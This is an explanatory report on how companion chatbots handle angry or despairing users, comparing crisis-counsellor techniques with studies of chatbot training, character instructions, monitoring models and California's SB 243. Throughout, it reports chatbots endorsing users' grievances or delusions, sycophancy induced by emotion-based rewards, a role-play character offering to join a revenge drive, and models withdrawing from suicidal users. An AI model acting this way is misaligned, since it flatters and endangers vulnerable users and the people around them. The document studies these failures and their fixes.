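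Few of these tests include a user who is simply angry. SIM-VAIL's five vulnerabilities and Transluce's three types of crisis do not include ordinary anger, and VERA-MH covers only suicide risk so far. SIM-VAIL's judge scores encouragement of harm to others, including advice to retaliate, and one of its users considers bombarding a partner with messages, but this is not a systematic test of how chatbots handle a quarrel.

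The focus on suicide is understandable, since the worst outcome is death and clinicians broadly know what a safe reply should contain. But anger can end in violence, and chatbots may be worse at handling it. In the logs from harmed users, chatbots discouraged violence much less often than self-harm.

Anger is also harder to score because the user may be right, so a judge shouldn't penalise all agreement. A tester can address this by deciding the facts in advance. In one version of the family dinner, the sister knew that the job loss was a secret and revealed it out of spite. In another, she thought everybody already knew. The simulated user describes the dinner in the same words both times and is certain that she did it on purpose.

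The chatbot shouldn't confirm the user's guess in either version. The tester could count how often it confirms the guess over 15 turns, separately score how heated its language is, and check whether the user ends up more inclined to ask the sister what happened or to get back at her.

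## How crisis counsellors calm a conversation

Crisis lines train people to talk to someone who is furious or hopeless without making the feeling worse. Volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, complete 30 hours of training before they start. Their conversations average 25 messages. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) describes their goal as guiding the texter towards a calmer state of mind.

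*Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, a 2012 consensus statement in emergency psychiatry by Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, contrasts the old aim of calming the patient with the newer one of helping the patient calm himself. I think the newer aim is better, because someone can go quiet and still not know what to do next.

### Seven moves

Guidance from crisis lines and emergency psychiatry covers all of the moves below, though no single manual lists them in exactly this form. The sample lines are invented replies to the user whose sister announced their job loss at dinner and the user who has failed an exam again.

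| Move | To the angry user | To the despairing user |
|---|---|---|
| Make contact | "I'm Sam, one of the counsellors. What happened tonight?" | "I'm Sam, one of the counsellors. I'm glad you wrote. What's happened?" |
| Reflect the feeling | "You're furious, and you felt exposed in front of everyone. Have I got that right?" | "You sound worn out, as if you've stopped expecting anything to work. Is that close?" |
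| Ask about danger | "Are you thinking of doing anything to hurt her, or yourself?" | "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days?" |
| Narrow to the immediate problem | "Which part of this do you have to deal with tonight?" | "What's the hardest thing to get through before morning?" |
| Widen the options | "You could ring her, write to her or leave it until Sunday. What else have you thought of?" | "What got you through the last time? Who helped, even a little?" |
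| Agree a next step | "So you'll stay off your phone tonight and ring her after work tomorrow." | "So you'll ring your brother now and email your tutor on Monday." |
| Hand over | "If it flares up again, text us. Is there anyone at home with you?" | "Shall I stay here while you ring him? And can we call you on Thursday?" |

The first two moves are part of what the 988 Lifeline, a network of over 200 American crisis centres, calls active engagement. Its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) defines this as deliberately building an alliance with the caller, and describes it as necessary for judging the danger and planning how to stay safe.

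Counsellors often don't ask about suicide. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* requires the Lifeline's counsellors to ask in every conversation, including those with angry users. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, a survey of counsellors at a telephone service without such a rule, 26% said they never asked concrete questions about suicide, or asked only if the caller brought it up.

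The last move can continue after the conversation ends. A rule change by the 988 Lifeline (2023) requires its centres to follow up with people who have current suicidal thoughts.

A counsellor seldom gets through the list in one pass. Richmond and colleagues describe a loop in which the clinician listens, finds something to agree with or validate, says what they would like the patient to do, then listens again. The clinician may have to repeat the message a dozen times or more before the patient takes it in, and beginners tend to give up too early. They also recommend short sentences and simple words, because agitated people have trouble processing speech. The statement's working group believes this approach often succeeds in under five minutes.

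### Agreeing without endorsing

An upset person's message usually contains an event, a feeling about it and a conclusion. The counsellor can acknowledge the event and the feeling without accepting or rejecting the conclusion.

Richmond and colleagues suggest three honest ways to agree with a patient. The clinician can agree with a fact, such as that the nurse has stuck the patient with a needle three times. The clinician can also agree with a principle. If a patient says the police disrespected him, the clinician can say that everyone deserves respect without judging what the police did. The third way is to agree with the odds, by saying that other people would probably be upset too.

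With the angry user, the event is the announcement, the feeling is fury, and the conclusion is that the sister meant to humiliate them. A counsellor could write, "She told everyone before you could. That was your news to share, and plenty of people would be furious." Here the counsellor uses all three kinds of agreement without commenting on the sister's motive. If the user replies, "So you agree she did it on purpose," the counsellor can answer, "She may have. I wasn't there, so I don't know. What would you want to say to her if she did? And if she didn't?" The user can then start thinking about what to do without having to give up the theory.

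With the despairing user, the event is another failed exam and the conclusions are "I'm useless" and "nothing is ever going to change". The counsellor might write, "You worked for months and it still went wrong. That would flatten most people." Here, the counsellor has to agree with the odds only about the feeling. "Most people who fail this often never pass" also agrees with the odds, and it could be disastrous. Flat contradiction doesn't work well either, because "of course you're not useless!" invites the user to list the evidence. If the user insists that it's hopeless, the counsellor can say, "I believe you that it feels permanent tonight. I don't think we can tell from tonight what next year will be like."

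Richmond and colleagues sometimes go further than validation, advising staff to agree with patients as much as possible. With a patient who believes that someone is following him, they suggest imagining how this could be true and asking him who would want to harm him. In an emergency department, this approach gets a frightened man talking to staff who will then assess and treat him. A chatbot that asked the same question every evening could help him build the delusion.

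### Why anger needs different handling

According to Richmond and colleagues, a person angry about a betrayal or humiliation wants others to hear him and take his feelings seriously, while a sad person wants something he has given up hope of having. The sad person therefore needs some reason for hope.

But clinicians set conditions for listening. In one example from the statement, police bring in a man who fought with friends after they teased him about his girlfriend's cheating. The clinician agrees in principle that his anger is justified, then says they want to hear more but can't until he regains control. If he says that nobody understands, the clinician replies that he may be right but they would like to try. The clinician also sets limits, and any consequence for breaking one must be reasonable and clearly related to what the patient did.

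When someone is angry at everything and wants a reaction, counsellors are advised to show no emotion and keep returning to the available choices. This would be a bad way to answer someone in despair, who could easily take a blank response as proof that nobody cares.

With a terrified patient, the clinician briefly matches the pace of the patient's speech, but not his fear. If the patient repeats "don't hurt me", the clinician answers "you're safe here" at the same speed and then slows down. The clinician is deliberately doing something close to mirroring, and it works only if the clinician slows down first and the patient follows.

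Untrained people seem to make a similar distinction. In *Neutral by Default* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 50 people played a voice assistant and replied to recordings of angry, sad and frightened speech. They rarely answered anger with anger. They gave more soothing replies to sadness, and more neutral replies that set boundaries to anger. However, they had been told to comfort or de-escalate, and software labelled the emotions in their voices, so the results are only a rough guide to what people do unprompted.

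The evidence that these techniques reduce anger is thin. Richmond and colleagues found few studies and based their advice largely on their own consensus. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*, a later review, reports that guidelines agree on trying verbal de-escalation first but that the evidence for doing so is low-quality.

### Listening in on helplines

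There is more research on suicidal callers. Brian Mishara and colleagues had observers listen silently to helpline calls in 2003 and 2004, and in 2007 they published results for 1,431 crisis calls. By the end of the calls, 48.7% of callers seemed less helpless and 40% more hopeful, according to 988 Lifeline's *Background Paper NSPL Risk Assessment Standards* (2016). Calls went better when the helper was empathetic and respectful, and when helper and caller worked on the problem together. Active listening alone, meaning mostly reflecting back what the caller says, was not linked to better calls.

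That last result suggests that a chatbot needs to do more than paraphrase feelings nicely. But none of these links proves cause and effect, because it is easier to be warm and solve problems with a caller who is already calming down.

The same study found that helpers did not ask 723 of the callers, just over half, about suicidal thoughts. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, add that 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards, and that in four cases the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. A fair comparison for a chatbot is therefore with real helpers, including their failures, rather than with a perfect human.

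Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines. Only two were randomised trials. Most of the others either took measurements at a single point or compared the same people before and after a call, with no control group. The reviewers rated 80% of the 33 studies as having a high risk of bias. In a 2007 before-and-after study, one of the few with results on anger, callers' anger, depression and hopelessness all fell during the call and had fallen further about two weeks later. But people ring when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway.

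Some studies have less encouraging results. Mishara's team later studied 1,206 calls in Quebec and found that the urgency of the caller's suicidal thoughts didn't change in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 7.8%.

### Does training counsellors help?

The best evidence comes from a study of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day course. Madelyn Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 17 centres to receive the training earlier or later, and used those still waiting as a comparison. Observers who didn't know which counsellors had taken the course rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people.

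*Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training* (2013) reports that callers improved more with trained counsellors. Hoffberg and colleagues give the sizes as odds ratios:

| By the end of the call, the caller seemed | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Less suicidal | 1.74 (1.39 to 2.18) |
| Less overwhelmed | 1.46 (1.18 to 1.82) |
| More hopeful | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.77) |
| Less depressed | 1.31 (1.01 to 1.71) |

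Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of callers became less suicidal with an untrained counsellor, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that to about 43%. The 30% is invented, but an increase of that size could be worth having.

The trained counsellors kept callers on the phone longer and talked more about reasons for living, mixed feelings about dying, and friends or relatives who could help. These behaviours went with better outcomes. But SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) notes that trained counsellors didn't show more empathy or ask more thoroughly about risk. The study randomised the training rather than the individual behaviours, so we can be fairly confident that the course helped but much less confident about which part of it did.

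Callers give similar reports. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. Even so, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

Callers who rated their counsellor higher on connection, joint problem-solving or safety planning were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. Each step up the four-step connection scale was associated with 24% lower odds of those thoughts returning. But callers who felt better two weeks later may have remembered the counsellor more kindly and given higher ratings as a result. Counsellors also asked 1,169 callers for permission to contact them and left out anyone who needed emergency services, so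 the people who did worst may be missing.

Newer trials are mostly inconclusive. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, studied 756 visitors to a Dutch chat line whose counsellors used either its standard five-phase method or motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons to change. Visitors' suicidal thoughts eased, but the study was not randomised, so it is a weak test of which method is better. A listing on Syfrah describes a randomised trial of software that gives call-takers feedback on how they assess suicide risk. Even a positive result might show only that counsellors ask better questions.

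### Patterns in millions of text messages

Text lines record every word, so researchers can look for patterns in far more conversations than observers could listen to. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) covers 80,885 conversations by 408 counsellors, and measures success by whether texters said in a follow-up survey that they felt better. Only 19.2% of conversations got a response, and texters who left in disgust may well have ignored the survey.

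The more successful counsellors paraphrased to check their understanding, thanked people for getting in touch, and tailored their messages to each person, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research could improve counseling on crisis help lines*. When counsellors brought up the future or wrote more positively, texters tended to do the same. The feedback loop that makes mirroring dangerous may therefore also let a calm speaker calm the other person.

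*Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, based on over 1.5 million conversations, examines a tension in all seven moves. Counsellors have to look backwards, by responding to what the texter has just said ("That sounds exhausting"), and push forwards, towards some resolution ("Who could you ring tonight?"). A counsellor who only looks backwards may never reach a next step, but pushing forwards too early will make them seem not to have listened.

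Crisis Text Line assigns texters to counsellors at random (*Adapting from Downturns*, 2026), so successful counsellors can't simply have picked the easier texters. This is a big advantage over most of the telephone research. But random assignment doesn't prove that a particular sentence works. For example, a counsellor may talk about the future because the texter already sounds better.

### Is a hotline number enough?

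When chatbots detect danger, they often just give the number of a crisis line. There is very little evidence that this helps. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes in *Chatbot Safety* that the only study of uptake found that about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many did.

Users who ring a crisis line may also not reach a counsellor. *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, an evaluation by OES, a US government research office, reports that in the months before August 2023, callers hung up on about 44% of 988 calls before the system routed them to a centre, and on another 11% of the remaining calls while waiting. About half of the calls therefore reached a counsellor. If a third of the users who saw the number rang once, and half of them got through, one user in six would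 reach a counsellor. The real figure could be lower, because fewer people may ring than say they will, or higher, because some ring back.

The office then ran a randomised trial on 393,789 calls. A shorter greeting, a more conversational voice and calmer music raised the share of calls that reached a counsellor by 0.7 percentage points. The effect is small, but the office estimates it would connect about 36,000 more calls a year.

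Referrals have a similar weakness. In the interviews by Gould and colleagues, about half of the callers remembered getting a referral to mental health services, but it made no detectable difference to any outcome. Plans for future crises did a bit better. Among callers with a plan, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those without one, though having a plan had no clear link with whether suicidal thoughts came back. Showing a helpline number is therefore a poor substitute for the rest of the conversation, or for staying with the user while they ring, but these findings are no reason for a chatbot to withhold it.

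### What a chatbot cannot borrow

Some of a counsellor's usefulness comes from the organisation behind them. At Mental Health Minnesota, which answers 988 calls, counsellors consult a supervisor, if one is available, when judging whether somebody is in immediate danger. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016) requires counsellors to take all actions necessary to prevent a caller's death while working with the caller as far as possible. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) covers 491 calls from people in immediate danger. In about three-quarters of the calls, the caller cooperated in staying safe, and in about a quarter, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation.

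A chatbot can write "I'm worried about you" but usually can't send anyone to help. Giving it that power would be risky, because counsellors treat involuntary rescue as a last resort and a false alarm could bring police to the door of someone who was writing a sad story.

A counsellor also has no character to play. Sam can tell the user to ring a friend, but Dorian, the jealous boyfriend, can't do that without breaking character. Richmond and colleagues also warn that clinicians make things worse when they retaliate or get defensive, and that sometimes the best thing to do is fetch help. A companion app has no colleague to fetch unless its developer builds in a substitute.

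The biggest difference between crisis counsellors and chatbots is that a counsellor's conversation has to end, because the shift does. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of 1,000 crisis conversations, counts a conversation as unsuccessful if the texter leaves without a proper close. A calm goodbye is a good result for a crisis line, but training a chatbot to get one more message would count it as a failure.

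Crisis lines have trouble with people who call repeatedly, and helpers describe feeling frustrated or incompetent with them. Companion chatbots are designed for repeated use. The harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged, on average, about 800 times as many messages as a typical Crisis Text Line conversation contains. A counsellor can validate the user's anger at the sister once and move on to tomorrow's phone call, but a companion that validates it every night for three months, in equally careful words, might lead the user into co-rumination and prolong the quarrel. Studies that follow callers for two weeks after one conversation can't show whether this happens.

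## Building de-escalation into a chatbot

Developers can build a counsellor's habits into a chatbot at several stages, from training to the live conversation. The most helpful stage depends on what is causing the escalation.

| Where it goes in | What the developer does | Cause it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues | Trains the model on conversations that validate, ask and open up options | Habits learned from forums and fiction |
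| Reward | Scores validation and endorsement separately | Rewards for engagement or approval |
| Character card | Tells the character what to do when a user is upset | Pressure to stay in character |
| Second model | Watches the chat and corrects or blocks replies | Any of the three, once a chat is going wrong |
| Handover | Connects the user with a person | None of them, but it can limit the harm |

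Developers could also make deeper changes, such as adding healthier examples to pretraining or limiting how far a model drifts from its assistant behaviour.

### Example dialogues

Crisis lines have the best examples of de-escalation, but developers can't easily get them. Crisis Text Line's 1.5 million conversations are too private to share publicly even with personal details removed, according to *Adapting from Downturns*. Public alternatives fit less well. Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) took 285,887 turns of dialogue for *DeEscalWild* from online videos of police dealing with civilians, as material for training officers. The anger in those videos is real, but a companion chatbot that talked like a police officer probably wouldn't comfort users.

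Clinicians can write examples instead, and developers may not need many. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies stopped most of Gemma's spirals into frustration. Those pairs targeted frustration in the model's own replies, though, and training it not to agree with a user's grievance may be harder.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest published effort of this kind. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad behaviour in three areas, then used them to train and score GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

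| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, live use | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' figures are less impressive than OpenAI's own, but the two aren't directly comparable. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations, while the other columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

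OpenAI wrote the criteria, trained the model to meet them and then measured how well it did. The automated scores therefore show that the training worked as intended, but they don't show whether users felt calmer afterwards.

One published ChatGPT reply shows the right skill, which is validating a user's fear without endorsing their explanation for it. The user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges that they are scared, tells them plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and asks which part frightens them most.

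Anger was not one of the three areas. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that added harm to others and trained the model to connect a request with earlier warning signs. In long test conversations, safe responses increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

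### Rewarding calm without rewarding agreement

A developer could also reward a chatbot for calming people down. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, had a language model play an upset user and update two numbers after every reply, each from 0 to 100: the user's negative emotion and their trust in the chatbot. The reward for one reply is

½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in trust / 100)

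If a reply lowers a user's anger from 80 to 70 and raises their trust from 20 to 26, its reward is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The training combines this with a reward for how the whole conversation turns out.

Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale where 0 means the user ended up no better or worse and 100 is a realistic good outcome. It scored +16.6 with a different model playing the user, so the gain wasn't limited to one simulator. Without the reward for individual replies, training raised the score only to −4.9.

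In the hardest scenes, a user pushed the chatbot to give in, and it had to hold firm while calming them. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested before this training left the user worse off in such scenes. The trained model scored +0.2, which means roughly no change for the user.

This reward has a loophole, because the quickest way to calm a furious person may be to tell them that they're right. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* by training a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varying the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which the forum had already reached a verdict.

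For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model sided with posters who were at fault about 3 to 4 percentage points more often. With no validation-seekers, that rate didn't change. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to side with everyone. The increase was nearly the same even for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong.

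Penalising endorsement was an unreliable fix. One type of penalty reduced endorsement in one training run and increased it in another. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who reward being challenged, which sounds promising but has not been tested.

Scoring endorsement separately could also help software choose between draft replies. In the invented example of the sister's announcement, the reply that endorsed the user's theory scored 0.82 and beat one that validated the feeling and asked a question, which scored 0.71. If the developer subtracted 0.3 for endorsement, the first reply would drop to 0.52 and the better one would win. The software would first have to recognise endorsement, which even clinically trained raters found difficult.

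A score for validation alone would be misleading, because a validating reply can also confirm a delusion or enable harm. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) counts how often this happens. For open-source models, it happened in 73 to 81% of validating replies to delusional users, compared with 28 to 38% in similar conversations about distress without delusions.

Role-play needs its own rule too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts endorsement into types but exempts anything a model writes in a fictional character's voice. That exemption is sensible for a novelist's villain, but it also means that Dorian, the jealous boyfriend, could tell a lonely user that her friend never cared about her, and this wouldn't count as endorsement.

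### Instructions in the character card

Written instructions are the easiest option because they require no training. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) based theirs on nonviolent communication, a method of resolving conflict that separates what happened from judgments about it. The model had to acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at other people's motives, offer options, and ask questions before giving advice.

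Three models each held 500 five-turn conversations with each of three simulated users. With the most stubborn user, Llama 3.1 made things worse in 64.4% of conversations under ordinary instructions and 56.4% under the new ones. The other two models improved by a similar amount. Some of the conversations that no longer got worse ended in stalemate, and others with a calmer user.

A few lines of text produced this modest gain. But language models played the users and scored the results, and the chatbots had no persona. Nobody knows what Dorian would do if his card told him both to be jealous of the user's friends and not to guess at their motives. On most apps the character's creator writes the card, so the company would probably have to add the calming instructions itself and give them priority over the card.

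Instructions to acknowledge feelings can also backfire if the chatbot does nothing else. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open mental-health chatbots, which gave crisis resources in 85 to 92% of replies to direct statements about suicide. But in longer conversations, the most common failure was to keep validating the user's feelings without offering a new perspective or way of coping. In one example, the user said by turn 12 that they saw no point in continuing, and the chatbot replied that their exhaustion was valid.

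Chandra and colleagues recommend counting a chatbot's validations and requiring it to offer a fresh perspective or a coping suggestion after a set number. In theory, this is a good defence against co-rumination. But their software searched for conversations that would fail, and its simulated patients could choose to become more distressed, so the validation may not have caused the patients' decline.

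### A second model that watches

Playing a character may keep a chatbot from detecting that a user is getting worse. A separate model that isn't playing a character can read the conversation and step in. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example for character chatbots, introduces one tool to measure the harm and another to reduce it.

#### Measuring the harm

The measuring tool, EmoEval, uses GPT-4o to play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. Each patient has a history and a set of beliefs based on a diagram cognitive therapists use. Three patients per condition talked to four popular Character.AI characters: a possessive demon, the Joker, the sadist Sukuna and the domineering chief executive Alex Volkov. Each patient had eight ten-round conversations with each character in each of two styles the app offered, "Meow" (quick and witty) and "Roar" (fast,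 with more strategic reasoning).

Before and after each conversation, the simulated patient filled in a clinical questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, which runs from 0 to 27. Any increase in the score counted as deterioration.

| Condition | Deterioration, Meow | Deterioration, Roar |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

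The paper's main result is that patients deteriorated in "more than 34.4%" of simulations. That is the lowest of the six averages, whose mean is 59%. But even a one-point rise in a patient's score counts as deterioration, and small rises may mean very little. For depression, clinicians treat a five-point change as meaningful. A longer version of the paper by Qiu and colleagues shows that 10.4% of the depression conversations in the Roar style reached that level. Most of those were with Alex, whose rate was 29.2% (7 of 24 conversations).

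Results from simulated patients may not hold for real ones. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, which ten rounds of chat can hardly change. GPT-4o had the conversation in its context when it completed the questionnaire the second time, so its answers may only reflect an inference that someone Alex had just insulted would feel worse. The researchers saw similar trends with Claude 3 Haiku, but that model could have made the same inference.

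The experiment also didn't include a kind character or a group that had no conversation, so it's unclear how much the scores would have risen anyway. All four characters were menacing, and another program steered the patients towards sensitive subjects. In the two-week study by Deng and colleagues, real people who had picked their own villains tended to feel better after talking to them.

#### Advice every three turns

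The second tool, EmoGuard, analyzes the conversation after every three turns. One part looks for signs of distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where the conversation could go. A fourth part, the manager, combines their output into a short note that advises the character and is hidden from the user. After a full set of conversations, another model examines those in which the depression score rose by three points or more and adds the likely causes to EmoGuard's instructions.

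Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on Alex in the Roar style and the demon in the Meow style. The share of simulated patients whose depression score rose by five points or more fell from 9.4% to zero with Alex and from 4.2% to zero with the demon. But elsewhere in the paper, they report rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for the same two characters without EmoGuard. They don't explain the difference, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If each test had the usual 24 conversations, a result of zero would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

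The published example is a mixed success. Without EmoGuard, Alex tells a desperate user that he is "not in the business of handouts". With it, he says that everybody feels vulnerable, but "only the weak let it control them". The second reply is calmer and still sounds like Alex, but it is a terrible thing to say to someone with depression.

#### Catching harmful replies

EmoGuard gives advice, so a harmful reply can reach the user before its next check. A guard model instead checks each reply and can block it. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for companion apps. They first tested ten models as companions to simulated users who pushed them towards specific kinds of harm. On average, the models behaved harmfully in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones.

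The guard learned where a conversation turns bad from two versions of each failed conversation, one cut off just before the first harmful reply and the other just after it. It scored 68.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, so it would still make plenty of mistakes. A general-purpose guard given the same rules scored about 37, partly because it did poorly on controlling or manipulative replies.

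Chi and colleagues propose a narrower check that looks for strong endorsement and adds another perspective where appropriate. It is probably the best fit for the calm agreement that worried them most, though they haven't tested it.

Some evidence also concerns danger to other people. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a monitoring layer on 662 conversations labelled by psychologists, 213 of which involved harm to others. The layer brought decisions about when to raise the alarm closer to clinicians' preferences.

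### Handing over to a person

A chatbot can hand a user over to human support without ending the conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental-health app in which a separate classifier checks everything the user writes. If the classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and a direct route to human support. Ash can keep talking below the banner, and the app monitors its replies more closely for up to five turns.

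Character apps could copy this, since a banner gives the user real information while the character stays in the conversation. But Ash's classifier doesn't process the chatbot's replies, so it wouldn't detect a character that was making things worse. It also screens only for suicide and self-harm. A furious user may need a friend who can come over, and a chatbot can help by asking who that might be and waiting while the user calls them.

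### When the anger leaves the story

Suppose a user is playing a knight whose brother has betrayed him, and the chatbot is playing Vane, a mercenary who hates traitors. Then the user writes, "This is my sister all over again. She told everyone on Sunday. I'm driving over there tonight and I'll make her sorry." The knight has no sister or car, so the user is probably talking about their own life.

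| Response | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Plays on | Vane hands you a blade. "Traitors only learn one way. I ride with you." |
| Refuses abruptly | "I can't continue this conversation. If you are in crisis, please contact a helpline." |
| Calms in character | Vane bars the door. "Nobody rides out angry tonight. Sit down. What did she say?" |
| Steps out briefly | "I'm pausing the story because this sounds real. Having that announced would make plenty of people furious. When you say you'll make her sorry, do you mean hurting her?" |

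Continuing the role-play amplifies the anger and endorses the plan. Vane may be referring only to the brother, but the user now has an ally for the drive.

The abrupt refusal is much better than continuing the role-play because it doesn't encourage anything. But it leaves an angry person alone with their car keys, without asking what they intend to do.

Vane's calming reply keeps the user talking and slows things down, and it may well be the best choice for a user who is upset but not dangerous. But the user can't tell whether "nobody rides out tonight" is advice or plot. If they answer "then I'll go at dawn", it's still unclear from the chat whether the sister is in danger.

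The chatbot can settle that by stepping out of the story and asking the user directly, as a crisis counsellor would. If it has misjudged the scene, the user can say so and the story can resume. If the user only wants to shout at her, the chatbot might ask what they want her to understand, suggest leaving the car until morning, and offer to go back to the story. If they do mean to hurt her, the chatbot should not return to the story. It should ask them to stay where they are, help them find someone to be with, and point them to emergency help.

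A possible threat to a real person therefore seems a good reason for the chatbot to step out of character, but ordinary frustration usually isn't. No published experiment seems to have compared how these four responses affect real users.

### Kind words, closed door

A chatbot can also withdraw politely. In Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one per message. The participants put these into their own words and coded the 829 replies from OLMo-2-32B, an open model.

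The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to somebody. But it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of replies, and it was about one-sixth as likely to do so after the seventh disclosure as after the first. When the seventh disclosure was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

It was also inconsistent about naming the danger. On the first turn, it named the danger about 85% of the time for past self-injury but only 27% of the time for past suicidal thoughts. It named the danger more often as the disclosures built up, so the inconsistency wasn't simply a failure to track the conversation.

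The study covers one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures, and the therapists weren't in crisis themselves. Still, someone who has just admitted to a suicide attempt could easily take a kind reply without a question as a sign to stop talking.

Rewarding a chatbot for further messages might fix this problem, but it would probably also lead the chatbot to invite everyone to stay, including people who need sleep. It would be better to reward it for inviting users to keep talking when they have just disclosed something dangerous, and for saying goodbye well when they have a plan and want to leave.

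### What users give up

Many users will not want these measures. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could send sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He said that the switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Someone attached to a particular character might notice the change just when they are most upset, and an adult could fairly object to being switched without being asked.

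False alarms also harm fiction by interrupting stories. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and it accepts some false alarms to catch more of these messages.

The loss of privacy may be the hardest drawback to reduce, since a monitor has to read the conversation. OpenAI's 2026 update also carries warning signs from one chat to the next in "safety summaries", short notes written by another model. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the update improved safe responses across separate chats by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns.

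But the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make a chatbot treat a crime writer as a threat. A smaller company might also protect such notes less well, or sell them. The dispute over Character.AI's chat histories shows that chats users wrote when they were most distressed can become an asset in a bankruptcy.

### What companies and laws require

Character.AI's main restriction is still its 2025 ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. The ban works only if the company knows a user's real age, and it doesn't protect adults. The platform's buyer will now have to decide how to enforce it.

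California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Operators must have a published protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

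The required protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not anger, so a character could agree every night that the user's sister is a monster without breaching that part of the law. Operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, starting in July 2027.
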